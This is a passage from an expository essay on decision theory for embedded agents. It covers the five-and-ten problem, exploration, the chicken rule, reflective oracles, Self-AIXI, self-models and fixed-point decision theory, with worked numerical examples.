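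Suppose that our agent gives the $10 a probability of 0.001. Nine tenths of that comes from a malfunction that leaves it with a total loss of 1,000, whichever bill it takes. The other tenth comes from harmless slips. Then

V($10) = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−1,000) = −899.

The $5 is worth 5, so the agent takes it.

Suppose the agent takes the $10 in about 1,000 of a million runs, and about 900 of those 1,000 are malfunctions. Then its act credence of 0.001 is calibrated, and −899 is the true average payoff over the runs in which it takes the $10. But those runs are the wrong reference class for deciding what to do. They are mostly malfunctions only because the agent takes the $5 whenever it is working properly.

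The causal formula avoids this mistake because it uses the same probability of a malfunction, 0.0009, for both bills. Taking the $10 is then worth 0.9991 × 10 − 0.0009 × 1,000 ≈ 9.09, and taking the $5 is worth about 4.10.

Soares and Fallenstein doubt that this solves the problem. The causal formula needs a model in which the action is a single thing that the agent can set, but a real machine's action comes from many transistors. A model that treats the action as separate from the hardware could leave out, for example, that an action needing more computation than others may overheat the machine.

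### Trying both

An obvious remedy is to make the agent take each action occasionally and observe the result. Demski and Garrabrant call this epsilon-exploration, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for small quantities. The agent's credence that it will take an action then partly reflects a probability that the program enforces. If the program takes the $10 at random on 1% of runs, a credence of at least 1% in taking it is calibrated for the same reason that a language model's sampling probabilities are.

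The agent still has to interpret the results properly. If it takes the $10 at random on 1% of runs and averages over all the runs in which it takes the $10, the malfunctions bring the average down to about −73. Random picks would have to make up about 18% of all runs before the $10 looked better than the $5. The agent can avoid this problem by averaging over only the random picks, if it can tell afterwards which runs those were.

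However, the agent must not know beforehand when it will explore. If it did, it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. To prevent this, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the agent take a different action if it becomes too sure of what it will do.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploration. In another of their examples, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals only as a rare random action, the theft might go unpredicted or unpunished, so the agent could learn that stealing is worthwhile. But if its policy were to steal, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it. Bell and colleagues' self-driving cars had the same problem, because other drivers responded to the cars' policy and not just to the individual act.

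Some actions, such as shutting itself down, also leave the agent no chance to use what it has learned. Garrabrant raises this problem in the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's post *Decision Theory* (2018), where a commenter proposes giving every action an infinitely small probability instead. The agent would never explore, but it would no longer divide by zero.

Garrabrant answers with twin agents that run the same code. Each faces the five-and-ten problem, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Even if an agent ignores every proof about its own action, it may be able to prove that its twin takes the $5, which makes the $10 look worthless. Garrabrant assumes that the agent takes the $5 when its proofs conflict, so the twin does too, and the proof is correct. The commenter replies that the twin also has an infinitely small chance of taking the $10, so nobody could prove that it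 takes the $5.

The same discussion covers the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it will do one thing does another. Bob responded to forecasts in the same way, but this agent responds to its own proofs. If it can prove only true statements, it can never prove which bill it will take. Garrabrant says that, given enough time, such an agent will prove that taking $5 gets it $5 and taking $10 gets it $10. The agent doesn't need to randomise. Its action is fixed, and an observer with stronger methods of proof may be able to predict that action even though the agent can't.

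Even the chicken rule may fail for an agent that doesn't draw all the consequences of what it has proved. Such an agent might prove "I take $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever proving "I take $5", and go wrong in the same way as before.

### Uncertainty about one's own computation

An agent with limited computing power has a better reason to be uncertain about its action, since it may not have worked out yet what it will do. Logical induction is a principled way to represent this uncertainty, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will have sensible expectations about the actions it doesn't take.

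Suppose the agent's credences come from a betting market. Traders can bet that taking the $10 would pay nothing, and the market cancels these bets if the agent takes the $5. A trader with enough money can make the $10 look worse than the $5, so the agent takes the $5. The market then refunds the bet, so the trader loses nothing even though the bet was wrong.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study agents with deterministic policies but require each agent's model to give every action a positive probability. Otherwise the agent could not consider an action it was certain not to take. They accept that the model will then disagree with reality. The small probabilities make the formulas work and need not be treated as forecasts.

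### Randomising at the threshold

Reflective oracles allow an agent to be accurate about itself without contradiction. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts from a problem with matching pennies. If each player is a program that simulates the other before choosing, each simulation contains another simulation, and neither program finishes.

They imagine a device, the oracle, that any program can consult. A program asks whether some machine M, which outputs 0 or 1 and may itself consult the oracle, outputs 1 with a probability above p. The rules are:

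- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

A machine can query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.7, then output the opposite of the answer. If the probability were above 0.7, the oracle would always return 1 and the machine would never output 1. If it were below 0.7, the oracle would always return 0 and the machine would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 0.7, and the oracle must return 1 in 30% of queries. Fallenstein and her co-authors use ½ in their example, and prove that an oracle can satisfy the rules for all such machines at once.

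An agent can use the oracle to choose. Suppose that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that the agent has two actions, worth u₀ and u₁. It describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2,

asks whether that probability is above ½, and takes action 1 if the answer is 1. If the $5 has a utility of 0.5 and the $10 a utility of 1, then the probability for the $10 is 0.75, so the agent takes it. The oracle randomises only when the two actions are equally good.

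When several such agents play a game, they always play a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, each shows heads exactly half the time. Their act probabilities are therefore the frequencies of real random draws, and an agent that knows those probabilities still can't tell what it will do next.

The oracle solves the problem of self-reference, but the five-and-ten problem also involves working out what would happen if the agent acted differently. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid that part by assuming the agent has a program that computes the result of each action, including those it won't take. Demski and Garrabrant's agent went wrong because it had to work out these results itself.

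Some ordinary programs can approximate a reflective oracle, though none can be one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) builds on a proof that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. That is, a program can produce a series of guesses that gets arbitrarily close to the oracle's probabilities, but it can't determine how close its current guess is.

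### An agent with a model of itself

AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and plans the best course of action on that basis. It doesn't need to predict its own behaviour, because its plan already specifies what it will do.

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces this planning with self-prediction. It assigns weights to many policies that it might be following. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that it updates these weights according to how accurately each policy predicts the agent's actions. It then takes the action with the highest expected value, assuming that it will *later* behave as the weighted policies predict. Like White's advice about the Mother's Day phone call, this method uses forecasts of later choices to make an earlier one.

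An agent may never test a bad forecast of its own later choice. Suppose it can either take a $5 bill in front of it or go to the next room, where it can choose between a $10 bill and an empty envelope. If it gives itself only a 40% chance of picking the $10, it values going next door at $4, so it takes the $5. It would have picked the $10, because it always takes the action that looks best. But it never goes next door, so it never finds out that the 40% was wrong.

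Self-AIXI also has to include its own policy in the set of policies it considers. This is hard because adding a policy to the set changes the agent's predictions, which can change its policy. Catt and colleagues assumed a suitable set without constructing one. Wyeth and colleagues show that one suitable set is all the policies that a program can carry out with a reflective oracle, since it contains a version of Self-AIXI that uses the same set. However, the 2023 proof that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI also needs an assumption about how the agent would behave in situations it doesn't reach, and Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown when this assumption holds.

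Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove the need for that assumption by making Self-AIXI explore, acting at random with a small fixed probability. They prove that if the agent's hypotheses include its own policy and the true environment, its performance eventually comes close to the best possible, within a margin that depends on how often it explores.

If the agent in the two-room example chooses at random 2% of the time, half of those random choices are wrong. It sometimes goes next door at random, and learns that it picks the $10 there 99% of the time. Going is then worth $9.90 on average, so it goes whenever it isn't choosing at random. The 1% chance it assigns to not picking the $10 is calibrated, because it matches how often it makes the wrong choice there at random.

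### One model for the agent and the world

Self-AIXI has separate beliefs about its policy and its environment, so its own actions are not evidence about anything else. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the work that introduced act credences at the start, instead consider whole universes. Each universe λ gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as for what it observes. If h is the history so far and w(λ | h) is the weight of a universe, then the agent's credence that it will take action a is

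ρ(a | h) = Σ w(λ | h) × λ(a | h).

Meulemans and colleagues call this the self-model. After the agent takes the action, the weights change to

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).

They change again in the same way when the agent sees what happens.

Suppose there are two universes with equal weight. In one the agent always takes the $10, and in the other it picks a bill at random. Its credence in taking the $10 is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. If it takes the $10, and the result of taking it was equally likely in both universes, the first universe's weight rises to ⅔ and the credence to about 0.83. After it takes the $10 ten times in a row, the credence is 0.9995.

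Whether this credence affects what the agent does depends on how it plans. One kind of agent looks for the best possible policy, taking only the predictions of what it will observe from its model. It ignores the self-model, as Spohn would recommend. Another kind looks only one step ahead and values each action by

Q(h, a) = Σ ρ(e | h, a) × [(1 − γ)r(e) + γV(h, a, e)],

where the sum runs over what the agent might observe next, e. Here r(e) is the immediate reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future matters. V is the value of everything after that, assuming that the agent's later actions follow the self-model. This agent uses its self-model for later choices, but doesn't use its credence in the present action as a reason for or against it.

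Both kinds of agent learn to predict themselves correctly if they give positive weight to the true universe, which includes how they choose their actions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the largest difference, across all future events, between the predicted and true probabilities then approaches zero with probability 1. They show that suitable sets of universes exist, using either reflective oracles or a new kind of predictor that can reason about programs that use it.

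If the agent's policy is deterministic, its credence in its next action approaches 1. This brings back the original difficulty, because the agent also needs predictions for actions it is nearly certain not to take. Meulemans and colleagues require a "grain of uncertainty", which means that the model must give every possible history and action a positive probability. They point out that including one completely random universe among those the model considers is enough.

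But that doesn't make the predictions sensible. Suppose the agent takes the $5 in every universe it considers except the random one, where the choice of bill doesn't affect the payoff. When it imagines taking the $10, all the weight goes to the random universe. If the average payoff there is less than $5, the agent takes the $5. The convergence theorem doesn't help, because it covers only the actions the agent takes.

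Meulemans and colleagues say their agents act as if they were choosing which universe to live in. If every universe is deterministic, considering an action rules out all the universes in which the agent does something else. The agent picks the action whose remaining universes are best on average. Its model then predicts that it will do what it has chosen.

### Choosing what to believe

FixDT, short for fixed-point decision theory, turns this idea into a rule. Abram Demski, who wrote the proposal, credits the name to Scott Garrabrant. Instead of credences, the agent starts with a function b, where b(p) describes what would happen if its credences were p. It may adopt only credences that satisfy

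b(p) = p,

which is the condition for a consistent forecast. If several sets of credences satisfy it, the agent adopts the one with the highest expected utility. It doesn't need a separate list of actions, because an action is just something in the world that responds to its credences.

Suppose that a robot has a credence of p that it will take the $10, and that its arm responds by taking the $10 with probability 3p² − 2p³. The consistent credences are 0, ½ and 1, with expected payoffs of $5, $7.50 and $10. The robot adopts the credence of 1, and its arm takes the $10. Here certainty is the result of the decision. It doesn't cause a division by zero, because the robot compares whole sets of credences and never asks what would happen given an action with a probability of 0. (Levi might not mind this, since the robot has no act credence until it decides.)

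The main difficulty is learning b. Suppose the robot gives weight w to the correct function and 1 − w to a pessimistic one, under which a credence of p makes it take the $10 with probability p/2. The consistent credences now satisfy

w(3p² − 2p³) + (1 − w)p/2 = p.

If w is 0.9, a credence of about 0.94 is still available. But if w is below 0.8, the only solution is a credence of 0. The robot is then certain that it will take the $5, and does so. Both functions predicted this, so neither gains weight, and the robot never learns that it could have believed it would take the $10.

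Even without a rival hypothesis, some consistent credences are hard to learn. If the robot's credence is 0.9, its arm takes the $10 on 97% of runs, so the evidence moves the credence towards 1. If its credence is 0.55, the arm takes the $10 on 57% of runs, so the evidence moves the credence away from ½. Demski expects an agent to be able to learn a consistent credence if the evidence moves nearby credences towards it, but not if the evidence moves them away. This isn't a problem here, because nearby credences move towards the best one, but in other cases they might move away from it.

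He gives the example of a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help to cause them. There are always about 5% more runs than the network forecasts. If it forecasts 100, there are 105, and if it then honestly raises its forecast to 105, there are about 110. A forecast of zero runs would be correct, but each correction based on the evidence moves the forecast further from zero.

The executives consider cutting every honest forecast by 10%. The network would then report 94.5 instead of 105, and there would be about 99 runs. The number of runs would start to fall, but the forecasts would no longer be the network's honest probabilities, and viewers who noticed the cut could reverse it.
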